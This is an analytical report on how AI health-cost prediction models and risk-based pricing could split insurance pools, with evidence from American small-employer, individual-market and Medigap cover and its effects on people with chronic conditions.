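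Delphi-2M's predictions also reflect how its data was recorded. Some volunteers' files included hospital records and others did not, and the model predicted blood poisoning at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. Shmatko and colleagues think some of these links are artefacts of incomplete data. An insurer that used such a model to set prices could charge people more because of where their records came from.

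Later models use far more data. Epic, which makes hospital records software, trained one called Comet on the records of 118 million patients. Comet simulates many possible futures for a patient and counts how often each event occurs. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) tested it on 78 tasks, and it generally matched or beat models trained for a single task. Its probabilities for next year's office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions closely matched how often they occurred, and these events account for much of a person's medical bill.

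Its successor has four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and also covers children. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79 for new asthma in children and 0.82 to 0.94 for death among adults in various care settings.

Health insurers cannot simply buy these forecasts because, according to Waxler and colleagues, only health systems that contribute records get access to Epic's data and the tools built on it. But insurers hold claims data, and the same methods work on it. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) describes transformers pretrained on hospital claims from across Japan and adapted to predict new diseases and new medicines within a year.

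More elaborate methods do not always predict disease better. *Development and validation of prediction models for stroke and myocardial infarction* compared several methods on German insurance claims from 371,006 people with type 2 diabetes. For predicting heart attacks within three years, ordinary regression had an AUC of 0.71, while the transformer and the other machine-learning methods had AUCs of 0.70 or 0.71. Only 3.5% of the patients had a heart attack. At a typical cut-off, roughly nine in ten of the people that even the best method flagged as high-risk would not have had one.

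### Why next year's bill stays uncertain

Hospital stays are a large part of what makes claims hard to predict. Flonner's data had about one stay for every ten people each year, but these stays accounted for 21% of spending. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that diagnoses do not show which of the people who share them will enter hospital in a given year. The cost of a stay is also hard to predict. Flonner's model came within 2% of the average cost of a prescription or an outpatient visit, but overestimated the average cost of a hospital stay by 57%.

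A change of treatment can have a similar effect. Morid and Sheng (2025), in *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models*, describe a patient with rheumatoid arthritis who moved from first-line to second-line drugs. In the United States in 2016, first-line drugs cost an average of $717 a year and second-line drugs $35,896. Their model identified the switch as important because it was already in the patient's claims. A year earlier, the patient's records might have shown little sign of it.

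Predictions are least accurate for the people with the greatest needs. Morid and Sheng tested their model on Medicare claims and found an average error of 28.9% for relatively healthy people, 47.3% for people with several complex chronic conditions, and 88.7% for people who were disabled or had kidney failure. Their design reduced the error most for the last group, from 116.9% to 88.7%.

This does not protect high-need patients from high prices, because a premium depends on the average outcome. *Using massive health insurance claims data to predict very high-cost claimants* (2019) describes a model, built from the claims of 48 million people, that predicts which members will cost more than $250,000 a year. Such members made up 0.16% of the insured population and 9% of costs. Among the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, the researchers expected to find 199 true cases, compared with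 about one in a random 500. Those 199 alone would bring the group's average cost to at least $99,500 a person. An insurer that charged by expected cost would charge all 500 at least that much, including the 301 the model was wrong about, because it couldn't tell in advance who they were.

### Beating a rival's price

An insurer can profit from a model that is wrong about most individuals if the model is still more accurate than its rivals' prices. Suppose a rival quotes two employers $6,000 per worker, and a better model predicts average costs of $5,000 per worker for one and $7,000 for the other. The insurer with the better model offers to cover the first employer for $5,500 per worker and makes no offer to the second. In any single year, either employer's costs may differ from the prediction by thousands of dollars, but the errors largely cancel out over several hundred such employers.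 The insurer then makes about $500 per worker before expenses, and the rival loses $1,000 per worker on the employers it keeps.

*Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans* (Kshirsagar, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of this idea, which used data on 14 million members of American employer plans from 2015 to 2017. The researchers worked at Lumiata, a health analytics company, and ran the test with a large insurer. They looked for employers that would cost at least 5% less than the insurer's own model predicted, so that the insurer could offer them a discount and keep their business.

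The insurer's model followed the industry's standard formula:

predicted cost = c × experience rate + (1 − c) × manual rate

The experience rate comes from the employer's own past claims. The manual rate comes from broader data on factors such as age, sex, location and industry. The weight c lies between 0 and 1, and it rises with the number of workers and the length of their claims history. The formula uses the group's total claims, so it treats a firm where one person had a huge bill the same as a firm with the same total where many people had moderate ones.

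Lumiata instead predicted each member's cost, using boosted trees and about 4,000 variables drawn from diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory tests and past spending. It averaged the predictions for each employer, and a second model corrected the average for factors such as workforce growth. The researchers then made predictions for 648 employers with about 350,000 members, without seeing those members' later costs.

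Lumiata's model had an R² of 0.334, compared with 0.265 for the insurer's. Both figures are for whole employers, where much of the random variation between individuals averages out, so they are not comparable with Franklin's 0.121. The model identified 84% of the employers that cost at least 5% less than the insurer had predicted, and 65% of the employers it flagged were in that group. Kshirsagar and colleagues concluded that the insurer could have cut its quotes by 5% or more for about half the employers and still made a profit. The improvement was greatest for employers with 500 or fewer members or less than eight months of claims history.

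The study proposed discounts but no increases. But it measured each tenth of the employers against the average for all 648, so while some cost less than predicted, others cost more. An insurer that gives discounts to the employers that cost less than predicted collects less money, and must either accept a lower profit or charge the others more.

The result calls for caution because Lumiata had a commercial interest in it, and the test used past renewals without changing any real prices. The test employers' costs also came from roughly the same period as the training data, which made them easier to predict than later costs would be. The insurer's own model did slightly better on one measure, ranking employers from cheapest to most expensive.

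### What insurers use AI for

The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) lists uses that its committee knew insurers had adopted or were considering, but it does not show how common each use is. It also counts regression models as AI, and these became the basis of many price lists in the 1990s, so an insurer that "uses AI" may be using a decades-old method.

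Some uses affect who gets cover and at what price. In life insurance, software can review an application and make an initial decision to approve it, assign a price tier or ask for more information. It can also summarise an applicant's medical file for a human underwriter. Some insurers offer lower premiums to customers who share data from a wearable health tracker. Insurers can also use AI to refine their risk classes as new claims arrive, and to set prices for existing customers at renewal.

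Many of the other uses concern claims and customer service. Insurers can use AI to sort incoming claims by complexity, pay small ones automatically and look for fraud. In health insurance, the American Academy of Actuaries emphasises help with finding care, claims processing, fraud detection and managing the health of whole groups of members. Chatbots answer questions about cover, and other tools remind people to take their medicines or warn them about a risk of chronic disease. None of these uses sets premiums, but one would expect insurers to use predictions in pricing where the law lets them vary premiums with health, which in the United States includes large employers and level-funded plans.

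The same prediction can serve both kinds of use. The model for members costing more than $250,000 was meant to select 500 people for extra care, with an expected net saving of $7.3 million a year. An underwriter could use the same list to decide whom to avoid. Blier-Wong warns that when an insurer uses a pretrained model for several tasks, information allowed in one calculation can reach another where the rules forbid it.

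### Has personalised pricing arrived?

Barry and Charpentier, among others, argue that personalised pricing has come more slowly than people predicted. Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Blier-Wong writes that insurers already have many notes, images and sensor readings but "often lack the modelling capability" to use them to predict losses. The latest pretrained models do not reliably beat boosted trees on ordinary insurance data, and Franklin barely improved on a government formula as measured by R². Insurers also have commercial reasons to move slowly. The American Academy of Actuaries warns that rapidly changing risk classes can confuse brokers and customers and attract regulators' attention.

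A pool can split long before every member has an individual price, because a rival insurer only needs to identify the pool's healthiest members. The measured gains from machine learning are largest in finding people with low costs.

Insurers can use predictions about individual workers to price an employer's plan. Lumiata's model scored every worker, but the employer would still have received a single price. Kshirsagar and colleagues report that employers with fewer than 500 enrolled people make up a third of medical insurance customers and produce half of the earnings, so insurers have good reason to compete for the healthy groups among them. After the pilot, the insurer asked for new predictions every month for all employers due to renew in the next four months.

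## Has risk-based pricing split a real health insurance pool?

The American small-employer insurance market comes closest to the pool in the earlier examples. Since 2014, insurers have had to use community rating for new small-employer policies, but a firm can leave the community-rated pool by choosing a level-funded plan. In seven states, fewer than a quarter of the people in small-employer plans are now in that pool.

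### How a healthy firm leaves, and returns

*Analyzing the impact of shifts to level-funded plans* (Perlman, Kartchner and Jensen, 2025), by three actuaries at the consultancy Milliman, gives an example of a level-funded plan. A firm covering 50 people pays $435 per person per month. Of this, $360 goes into a fund for claims and $30 pays for administration. Another $20 buys stop-loss cover for any one person's claims above $100,000 a year. The last $25 buys stop-loss cover for the group's other claims once they exceed the $216,000 in the fund. The firm therefore pays $261,000 for the year and can't owe more. If claims come to only $230 per person per month, the firm and the plan's provider split the unspent $130 equally, and the firm gets back $39,000 for the year.

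For the firm, this is close to ordinary insurance, but the law treats it differently. Only $45 of the $435 is an insurance premium, and it pays for stop-loss cover, which is exempt from community rating and guaranteed issue, so the provider can price the plan on the group's health. Perlman and colleagues list past claims, outside data vendors and members' health questionnaires as possible sources of information. Louisiana lets stop-loss cover start at $10,000 per person, which makes the arrangement tolerable for firms too small to risk paying large claims themselves.

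A firm's stop-loss premium can rise when its members fall ill. Perlman and colleagues imagine three firms, each covering 20 people with no chronic illness at the start. Two years later, one firm is still healthy, the second has two members with diabetes, and the third has three with diabetes and two with cancer. In the community-rated pool, all three premiums would rise by the same 8%. A stop-loss insurer might leave the healthy firm's premium unchanged, raise the second firm's by 15% and raise the third's by 50%. The third firm would then have a strong reason to return to the community-rated pool, where insurers must accept it at the common price. An adviser quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had seen clients save tens of thousands of dollars with level-funded plans who then "had to revert as their risks rose."

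Suppose the pool's premium is $5,000 per worker, and a firm's expected cost is $4,000 per worker for nine years and $14,000 in the tenth. If the firm stays in the pool for all ten years, its premiums exactly cover its costs. If it joins only for the tenth year, the pool loses $9,000 per worker, and other firms have to make up the difference.

Risk adjustment, which moves money from insurers with healthier members to those with sicker ones, doesn't solve this problem. It applies only to insurers inside the community-rated pool, so level-funded plans pay nothing into it.

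### What changed between 2014 and 2024

*Health Insurance Options for Small Businesses* (2026), a CBO report, provides the main evidence. The table combines the enrolment shares and totals in *Nearly half of small business employees are not offered health insurance*, a summary of the CBO report in the trade publication Becker's. The numbers of people are calculated from those figures.

| Type of small-employer plan | 2014 | 2024 |
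|---|---|---|
| Community-rated under the Affordable Care Act | 22% (3.7 million people) | 50% (9.3 million) |
| Older plans exempt from those rules | 60% (10.1 million) | 4% (0.7 million) |
| Experience-rated and similar plans | 18% (3.0 million) | 46% (8.6 million) |

Rosanes, in *Half the small-group market has left ACA plans*, describes a market that has "quietly split in two". More people had community-rated cover in 2024 than in 2014, so the headline is misleading. In 2014, most people were still in older plans, which the law allowed to continue for a time. As those plans closed, community-rated and experience-rated plans each gained about 5.5 million people. The community-rated share peaked at 60% in 2018 and then fell to 50%. Word & Brown dates the 60% to 2014, apparently confusing it with the older plans' share.

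The community-rated pool therefore never covered the whole market. Some firms probably moved directly from an older plan to an experience-rated one, and the pool has been losing market share since 2018. Rosanes attributes most of the shift to level-funded plans. Association health plans also grew, from 650,000 people to 1.3 million, but that increase is only about an eighth of the growth in experience-rated cover. BenefitsPRO (2024) reports an estimate that roughly 40% of employers with 3 to 99 workers were using level-funded plans, up from fewer than 10% of small firms in 2018.

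From 2014 to 2024, premiums rose 46% in community-rated plans and 35% in experience-rated ones, a difference consistent with adverse selection. In 2024 alone, they rose 6.1% and 2.6%, respectively.

The national difference is modest, however. If both kinds of plan had cost the same in 2014, the community-rated ones would have cost 8% more by 2024. Premiums for large employers, which were never in this pool, rose 47% over the same decade, almost exactly as much as community-rated premiums. If the whole community-rated pool were collapsing, its premiums should have risen much faster than that.

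The effect could be larger than it appears, for two reasons. First, firms can hold down premiums by choosing plans that make workers pay more of their own medical bills. In 2026, deductibles (the amount a worker pays before cover starts) were 48% higher at small firms than at large ones (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Small employers pay more for equivalent health insurance*). Second, the community-rated pool may have been unusually costly in 2014, because firms with healthy workers had the most reason to keep their older plans. If so, premiums would have risen more slowly as those firms joined later.

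The evidence is stronger in some states. In 2020, community-rated plans had less than 25% of small-employer enrolment in two states, Ohio and Wyoming. By 2024, Georgia, Indiana, Kentucky, Missouri and South Carolina had joined them, and the share was 10% or less in Ohio, Kentucky and Georgia. Rosanes reports that premiums in such states grew much faster than the national average. In Michigan, 83% of enrolment was still community-rated, and premium growth was among the slowest in the country.

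Community-rated premiums rose by an average of 89% over the decade in the 12 states where they grew fastest and 31% in the states where they grew most slowly. A $5,000 premium in 2014 would have reached $9,450 in the first group and $6,550 in the second.

### A simulation of ten years of departures

Perlman and colleagues also estimated how far such a split could go, in *Simulating the future impact of shifts to level-funded plans* (2025). They started with 14,315 small groups insured by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Louisiana, all placed in the community-rated pool. For each later year, they drew every group's change in costs at random from changes the insurer had seen in groups of similar size and starting cost. They then let groups switch between the pool and level-funded plans.

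In the most cautious of three scenarios, a group considered leaving if its past costs were at least 50% below the pool's average for groups with similar ages and plans. Each such group had a 7% chance of leaving that year. In the other two, the thresholds were 40% and 30% below the average, and the chances of leaving were 12% and 18%. A level-funded group whose costs were above the pool's average by the same percentage had a 50% chance of returning. The actuaries ran each scenario 10,000 times.

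| Scenario | Share of members still in the pool in year 10 | Monthly claims per person in the pool | Monthly claims per person in level-funded plans | Pool's cost compared with all groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low switching | 76% | $794 | $412 | 15% higher |
| Medium switching | 57% | $897 | $441 | 29% higher |
| High switching | 39% | $1,067 | $472 | 52% higher |

Departures have a large effect because costs vary widely among small groups. In the insurer's 2023 data, groups costing more than $1,000 per person per month accounted for 9% of members and 38% of spending. Most groups cost less than the average, and about half had costs low enough to consider leaving even in the most cautious scenario.

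At most 1.3% of all groups returned to the pool in any year of any scenario, so most of the rise in the pool's costs came from healthy groups leaving. The level-funded groups also became more expensive. In the low-switching scenario, their costs rose from 23% of the overall average in the first year after switching began to 60% by year 10, probably because a small group's low costs in one year are partly luck and later move back towards the average.

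The simulation assumes that low-cost groups leave the pool, so it was bound to find that the pool becomes more expensive. Its contribution is an estimate of how much, which depends heavily on switching rates that Perlman and colleagues call "theoretical assumptions". They also assumed that groups of every size could get a level-funded plan and that no employer stopped offering cover. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Louisiana, which paid for the work, is the state's largest seller of community-rated small-employer policies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that level-funded plans do harm.

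In the medium scenario, 43% of members end up outside the pool, close to the 46% in CBO's national figures for 2024. The people left in the simulated pool cost about twice as much in claims as those in level-funded plans, but nationally, community-rated premiums have grown only 8% relative to experience-rated ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures claims and the other measures premium growth from an unknown starting gap. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that real firms sort themselves by health less sharply than the simulated ones.

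### Other reasons for rising premiums and departing firms

General growth in medical costs explains most of the recent premium increases. Insurers proposed a median increase of 14% for community-rated small-employer plans in 2027, according to *How Much and Why Premiums Are Going Up for Small Businesses* (2026), a KFF analysis. Becker's reports that the median insurer expected underlying medical costs to grow by 10.8%. For 2026, the median proposed increase was 11% and cost growth was about 9%, according to *How Much and Why Premiums are Going up for Small Businesses* (McGough, Vu and colleagues, 2025). This leaves roughly two or three percentage points a year for everything else, including a less healthy pool. An extra three points a year would still add about a third to premiums over a decade.

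The differences between states may also come from market concentration. Hospital groups or insurers that dominate a market can charge more, and Rosanes notes that concentration also affects premiums. CBO calls the pattern consistent with adverse selection but doesn't say that selection caused it. However, high hospital prices should also raise the cost of level-funded plans, so they can't easily explain a growing gap between the two kinds of plan in the same state. Comparing the two within each state, for firms with similar benefits, would be a better test than comparing Ohio with Michigan.

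Some firms have reasons to leave the pool that have little to do with health. Levin-Scherz points out that self-insured plans avoid some state taxes and don't have to cover every benefit that states require. In Massachusetts, for example, self-insured plans can leave out the generous fertility benefits that insured plans must include. A firm of average health could save money this way, and its departure would shrink the pool without making it sicker. Firms that stop offering insurance also shrink the pool, but their departure can't explain why experience-rated plans grew so much while total enrolment in small-employer plans rose by 1.7 million.

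Community rating drives away firms with healthy workers, as its critics say, because it charges them more than their own expected cost. The extra charge is the cross-subsidy that the rule is meant to create. Ending community rating would remove these firms' reason to leave, but it would split the pool at once by giving each firm its own price.

Edmiston, Chen and Brekke (2025) write in *Trends, Challenges, and Options in Small Group Health Insurance* that before 2014, insurers relied heavily on health status and past claims to set small firms' premiums, so one worker's illness could sharply raise the premium for a whole firm. In surveys from that period, about 75% of small employers without health insurance gave unstable premiums as the main reason. The share of firms with fewer than 50 workers that offered coverage fell from 41% in 1989 to 34% in 1991.

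The same federal rule applies in Michigan and Ohio, so the rule alone can't explain what happened in Ohio. Firms with healthy workers also need a cheaper alternative, and states differ in how easy they make it to get one, partly because some restrict stop-loss cover for small firms. CBO expects these firms to respond if Congress gives them another alternative. It estimates that H.R. 2528, a bill on association health plans, would add about 725,000 people a year to those plans, including 570,000 who would otherwise have bought cover in the individual or small-employer markets.

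NFIB (2025), a small-business lobby, reports that average premiums for small firms in Windham County, Connecticut, more than doubled in ten years. Connecticut is not among the seven states where community-rated enrolment has fallen below 25%, so premiums can evidently rise sharply even where the pool has not shrunk that far. Edmiston and colleagues, in a report from the research centre of the state insurance regulators' association, consider NFIB's prediction of "an inevitable collapse" arguably overstated. That seems right for the country as a whole, but it is less reassuring in Ohio, Kentucky and Georgia, where at least nine in ten people in small-employer plans are already outside the community-rated pool.

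### How much of the split is due to AI?

No one has measured AI's share of the split. CBO's figures are grouped by type of plan and do not separate firms that insurers selected with a machine-learning model from those selected with a questionnaire. Insurers have priced small firms on health for decades, and in Milliman's simulation, the pool splits based only on each group's claims from the previous two years.

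Milliman's first paper allows a rough estimate of how much more the average cost of those left in the pool could rise if prediction improved. Perlman and colleagues removed the insurer's small groups that turned out to be cheapest in 2023. This took out 15% of the members and raised the average cost of the rest by 15%. No insurer could have picked those groups so well in advance. When the actuaries instead chose groups by their costs in 2021 and 2022, removing the same share of members raised the average by 10%.

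Past claims alone therefore produced two-thirds of the effect of perfect foresight. Even the best model could add only part of the remaining five percentage points, because much of a small group's cost in any year is due to chance.

This estimate holds the number of departures fixed, but AI might change that number. A firm with one unlucky year looks expensive based on past claims, but a model that used each worker's diagnoses might correctly classify it as healthy and justify a low offer. A new insurer may also lack the firm's past claims, which would make purchased data and a model to interpret them more important. In Lumiata's test on employer plans, predictions improved most for smaller groups and those with short claims histories, but Lumiata did not test whether such predictions drew firms out of a community-rated pool.

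### Two pools that changed without better prediction

The economists David Cutler and Sarah Reber studied the 1990s collapse of Harvard University's expensive health plan. It collapsed because the university changed how much it paid towards each plan, and no insurer had to assess anyone's health. The collapse took only a few years, while the community-rated pool for small employers still covers millions of people after a decade. Harvard's staff could switch plans individually, but the owner of a small firm usually chooses for everyone, so a healthy worker with a sick colleague may have no cheaper group plan to move to.

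Harvard's sicker staff could also join one of the cheaper plans at the same price as everybody else, although they might have to give up their doctors. A small firm with sick workers lacks that option because a level-funded provider can charge it more.

The individual market lost members in 2026 because of a change in subsidies. Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 had temporarily capped what people with higher incomes paid for a standard plan at 8.5% of income, or $5,950 a year for someone earning $70,000. The Century Foundation notes that the government let these enhanced subsidies lapse. Many people then faced much higher prices for the same cover, even though insurers still could not consider their health.

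Anderson, Chin and Cohen, in *Who Paid, and Who Stayed?*, collected data from 80% of this market for Wakely, an actuarial consultancy. They estimated that enrolment would fall by 17% to 26% in 2026, and that the average member's expected need for care would rise by 2.9% to 6.5% as healthier people left.

If the smaller fall in enrolment is paired with the smaller change in health, and the larger with the larger, the expected costs of the people who left were about 14% to 19% below the average. In the first year of switching in Milliman's simulation, the groups that moved to level-funded plans cost 68% to 77% less than average. The loss of subsidies pushed out many people who were only somewhat healthier than those who stayed. Pricing on health can draw away the lowest-cost members first, so a pool's average cost can rise as much even if far fewer people leave. In the simulation's medium scenario,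 the pool's average cost was 5% above that of all groups together after only about 5% of its members had left.

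## What happens to people with complex conditions when cover is priced on health?

Before 2014, insurers in 45 American states could examine the health of anyone who wanted to buy their own cover. Applicants had to report the past year's doctor's visits, prescriptions and test results, and let the insurer read their medical records. *Pre-existing Conditions and Medical Underwriting in the Individual Insurance Market* (Claxton, Cox and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the guides insurers gave their agents. At least half the guides listed diabetes, epilepsy, haemophilia, multiple sclerosis, heart disease and pregnancy as grounds for automatic refusal. One insurer in Illinois also refused people who took certain medicines, including insulin, the breast cancer drug tamoxifen and the blood thinner warfarin.

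Claxton and colleagues estimate that 27% of American adults under 65, or 52 million people, had a condition in 2015 that would probably have made them uninsurable under the old rules. Most of them had cover through an employer or a public programme, so the rules would have mattered to them only if they lost that cover.

### Refusals, surcharges and exclusions before 2014

From 2007 to 2009, the four largest for-profit health insurers refused more than 651,000 people because of their medical history, about one applicant in seven. Waxman and Stupak (2010) report this figure in *Coverage Denials for Pre-Existing Conditions in the Individual Health Insurance Market*, a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. One company listed 425 diagnoses that could lead to permanent refusal. Another told its staff they no longer had to review 14 kinds of applicant before refusing them, including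 candidates for surgery and women who had received infertility treatment in the past five years.

Refusals at the four companies rose by 49% over the period, while applications rose by only 16%. *At Risk*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, attributes the weakness of the individual market partly to insurers' "increasing success in screening out applicants with pre-existing conditions". The rise in refusals could reflect better screening or a change in who applied. Many Americans lost their jobs in the recession of those years, and some who then had to buy their own cover were probably in poor health.

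GAO's *Private Health Insurance* (2011), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, covers far more insurers. In the first three months of 2010, 459 insurers turned down 19% of applications and offered about 20% of applicants a premium above the standard rate. According to industry figures that GAO cites, insurers in 2008 refused 5% of applicants under 18 and 29% of those aged 60 to 64.

Insurers' refusal rates don't show how many people ended up without cover, because someone refused by one insurer might have been accepted by another. The rates also depend on who applies. Kaiser Permanente refused 32% of applicants in Maryland but 17% in Colorado, according to KFF Health News' *Health Insurers Deny Coverage To Many Who Apply For Individual Policies*, and the company said that applicants' age and health differed between markets. Refusal rates also leave out the many sick people who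 never applied because an agent had told them not to bother. In a survey by the Commonwealth Fund (2009), a health research foundation, 36% of adults who had tried to buy individual cover in the previous three years said that an insurer had turned them down or charged them more because of a condition.

KFF's *How Health Insurers Responded to Applicants with Pre-existing Conditions* (2020) describes the 2001 results of a test that used invented applicants to see how insurers treated particular illnesses. Insurers refused an applicant with HIV every time. They refused a woman who had survived breast cancer seven years earlier on 43% of her applications and offered her a surcharged or limited policy on another 39%, sometimes permanently excluding cancer. Claxton and colleagues report that even a young woman with hay fever received only three standard offers from 60 applications. Five insurers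 refused her, six added a surcharge averaging 25%, and 46 limited her benefits, three of them by excluding her entire upper respiratory system.

An exclusion leaves people with cover for everything except the illness they already know about. At one of the four large companies, 14.7% of individual customers had a policy that excluded a condition or set a higher deductible for it. Many policies also had a general clause that excluded any condition that existed before the policy began, usually for the first year. Claxton and colleagues describe a baby in Arizona who was uninsured for about two weeks after birth while an insurer processed the application. A few months later, a specialist found a rare disorder that had fused her skull bones too early, and she needed a $90,000 operation to prevent brain damage. The insurer refused to pay because she had been born with the disorder, and the state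 regulator agreed that it could.

Insurers often looked for such reasons only after a large claim. A preschool teacher in Colorado passed her insurer's health check, and five months later a driver fleeing the police hit her car, leaving her with bills of $185,000. The insurer then searched her records, found medical visits she had not disclosed, including one for shortness of breath, and cancelled her policy. Four years later, a jury ordered the insurer to reinstate it and pay $37 million in damages.

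*High-Risk Pools in the Individual Health Insurance Market* (Hempstead and Cohen) estimates what would happen if today's individual market sorted people by diagnosis again. About a quarter of members have a diagnosis or prescription that marks them as potentially costly, for conditions ranging from asthma and diabetes to heart failure. Separating them would cut a healthy person's yearly premium from about $7,000 to $2,500 and raise the premium for someone with one of these conditions to more than $21,000. Federal subsidies would absorb the increase for most people, but those who don't qualify would pay it themselves.

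### Where insurers still ask about health

Medigap, the supplementary cover for people in traditional Medicare, still works much as the individual market did before 2014, except during protected periods. Freed and colleagues calculate that 74% of people in Medicare Advantage, or 20.9 million, have a condition that could lead a Medigap insurer to refuse them. About a quarter have chronic kidney disease, and about a fifth have diabetes with complications. Insurers can also refuse people because of a recent hospital stay.

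Not all of these people want a Medigap policy. But someone who chose Medicare Advantage at 65, when healthy, may become seriously ill at 72 and want to move to traditional Medicare, perhaps to see a particular specialist. The move is allowed, but without Medigap the patient would face bills with no upper limit. Minnesota has reduced this risk since August 2026 by giving people aged 65 to 70 one chance to buy a policy late, at a surcharge that starts at 15% and will reach 35% in 2030.

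Disabled people under 65 have less protection. Only 8% of those in traditional Medicare have a Medigap policy, compared with 50% of older members. Part of the gap exists because many disabled people have low incomes and get similar help from Medicaid.

In life, disability and critical illness insurance, the price and availability of cover depend heavily on whether a person applies before or after a diagnosis. Someone who buys a 20-year life policy at a fixed premium and develops multiple sclerosis a year later keeps the original price, while someone who applies a year after the same diagnosis may face a surcharge or a refusal. Disability cover is even harder to get, because the illness already diagnosed is the most likely reason for a claim. If the insurer excludes that illness, the policy pays only if something else stops the person working.

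Travel insurance raises the same problem for the length of a trip. A British traveller with heart disease who buys a policy that excludes it would have to pay for treatment of a heart attack abroad. Insurance Times, a British trade publication, reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct in the UK, worries that highly personalised pricing could put insurance out of reach of the people most at risk. The regulator's concern is about where the whole industry may be heading, and it does not claim that this has already happened.

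### A higher threshold for one employee

American workers have more protection than people who buy their own cover. GAO notes that federal law forbids an employer's plan from denying a worker enrolment because of poor health. But stop-loss insurance protects the employer, and its insurers can use a practice called lasering, in which they name a person whose costs they expect to be high and either set a higher threshold for that person's claims or exclude that person altogether.

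Suppose an employer covers 50 people, and its stop-loss insurer pays any part of a person's claims above $100,000 a year. One worker has haemophilia and needs treatment that costs $400,000. The insurer would normally pay $300,000 of that. If the insurer sets a threshold of $400,000 for this worker, the employer must pay that $300,000 itself, which is $6,000 for every person in the plan. The level-funded firm in Milliman's earlier example paid $5,220 per person for the whole year.

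The worker stays insured and pays the same premium as everyone else. But the employer now knows roughly how much that worker will cost it, and has a financial reason to want them to leave. A small firm can share the cost with others by returning to the community-rated pool, but a larger firm has no such pool to join.

A wrong prediction does less harm when the insurer uses it to laser someone, by raising the threshold for that person, than when it uses it to raise the premium. If the person turns out to need little care, the employer pays nothing extra under the laser, but would still have paid the higher premium. Lasering therefore does the most harm when the prediction is right, as it usually is for someone who needs the same expensive medicine every year.

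### What people lose when their risk can change

People who are healthy when they join a pool can later become high-need patients. Ordinary one-year insurance pays their medical bills but leaves them with reclassification risk, which is the risk that insurers will charge them more at each renewal for as long as the illness lasts.

The pool of 1,000 can also represent a group of young adults who don't yet know their future health. Each has a 10% chance of developing the condition that raises expected cost from $2,000 to $20,000. Before anyone knows who will develop it, all of them would accept a shared premium of $3,800, because it costs no more on average than taking the risk. If a perfect test identifies the 100 before anyone signs a contract, the other 900 no longer have a reason to share the cost, and it is too late for the 100 to insure against getting the condition.

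The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that accurate information can leave everyone worse off, judged by their prospects before it arrived, because people can't insure against something that everybody already knows. In the example, the test leaves total medical costs unchanged but replaces a guaranteed cost of $3,800 with a gamble between $2,000 and $20,000. The argument is weaker when the information has other uses. A test that allowed doctors to prevent the condition could be worth far more than the insurance it destroyed. The information also doesn't do this harm if people signed a long-term contract before it arrived.

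In *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) estimated how much such a gamble would cost people over a lifetime. They used medical claims and plan choices from a large American employer's staff to simulate a market in which everyone must buy one of two one-year plans. One covers about 90% of average medical costs and the other about 60%. Under community rating, the generous plan attracts sicker people and its price rises until nobody buys it, a process called adverse selection. Everyone has the basic plan, at $4,051 a year. A person with typical aversion to risk would pay $619 a year to have the generous plan at its average cost instead.

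Handel and colleagues then let insurers sort people into four equal groups by predicted cost. The healthiest quarter could buy the basic plan for $289, and more than a third of them bought the generous one. The sickest quarter had to pay $9,802 for the basic plan. A 25-year-old who did not know which groups they would fall into over the years would pay $3,082 a year until age 65 to have community rating instead. That is about half of average yearly medical spending in the data, and five times the cost of adverse selection.

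| Health groups that insurers may price separately | People who choose the basic plan | Yearly loss compared with community rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | $1,920 |
| 4 | 90% | $3,082 |
| 10 | 83% | $5,357 |
| 20 | 81% | $8,590 |
| 50 | 63% | $11,578 |
| A separate price for each level of risk | 27% | $14,733 |

When insurers price cover more finely on health, more people buy generous cover, as defenders of finer pricing predict. But the loss from unpredictable premiums grows much faster than the gain from better cover. This is the most direct evidence of how more precise prediction could affect people over a lifetime if insurers were free to use it.

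The dollar amounts should be read with some caution. The largest loss in the table is more than twice average medical spending because the people in the model greatly fear the years in which their premium would be enormous. The model also assumes that they could pay it. The table assumes that income stays the same throughout life, but managers' pay rose steeply with age. If they could not borrow, pricing in four groups was worth $886 a year more to them than community rating, because their premiums were low when they were young and earned less. Even managers lost $2,359 a year with 50 groups, and other staff lost under every version. The managers' gain disappears if insurers are allowed to charge by age, as American insurers already do.

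### How much protection a promise to renew gives

Handel and colleagues assume that insurers set a new price every year based on each person's current health. An insurer can instead offer guaranteed renewability, a promise to renew a policy without charging the customer more for an illness that began after they joined. Customers can still leave whenever they like.

A contract that doesn't raise premiums for members who fall ill is expensive at the start. Suppose all 1,000 members cost $2,000 in the first year, and 100 of them develop the condition and cost $20,000 in the second. Healthy members can buy cover elsewhere for $2,000 in the second year, so the insurer will lose them if it charges more. If it charges everyone $2,000, it will be $1.8 million short. It must therefore charge each member an extra $1,800 in the first year, before anyone knows who will fall ill, which brings the first-year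 premium to $3,800. If the condition lasted 20 years, the extra charge would be $36,000, ignoring interest. Few young people could afford that, so in practice such contracts can cover only part of the risk.

Before community rating reached them, small American employers had some protection against premium increases when their workers' health worsened. Fleitas, Gowrisankaran and Lo Sasso (2025), in *Reclassification Risk in the Small Group Health Insurance Market*, studied more than 12,000 employers that bought cover from one large insurer between 2012 and 2015. When an existing customer's expected claims rose by $100 per person, its premium rose by only about $11. When they compared different employers, which also captures the price each paid on joining, an extra $100 of expected claims went with up to $68 of extra premium.

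In one illustration, a firm has five workers, one of whom develops an illness that costs $25,000 a year. If the insurer passed on the whole cost, the premium would rise by $5,000 per worker. If it passed on 11%, the premium would rise by $550 per worker. If the firm then moved to another insurer that passed on 68%, the increase would be $3,400 per worker.

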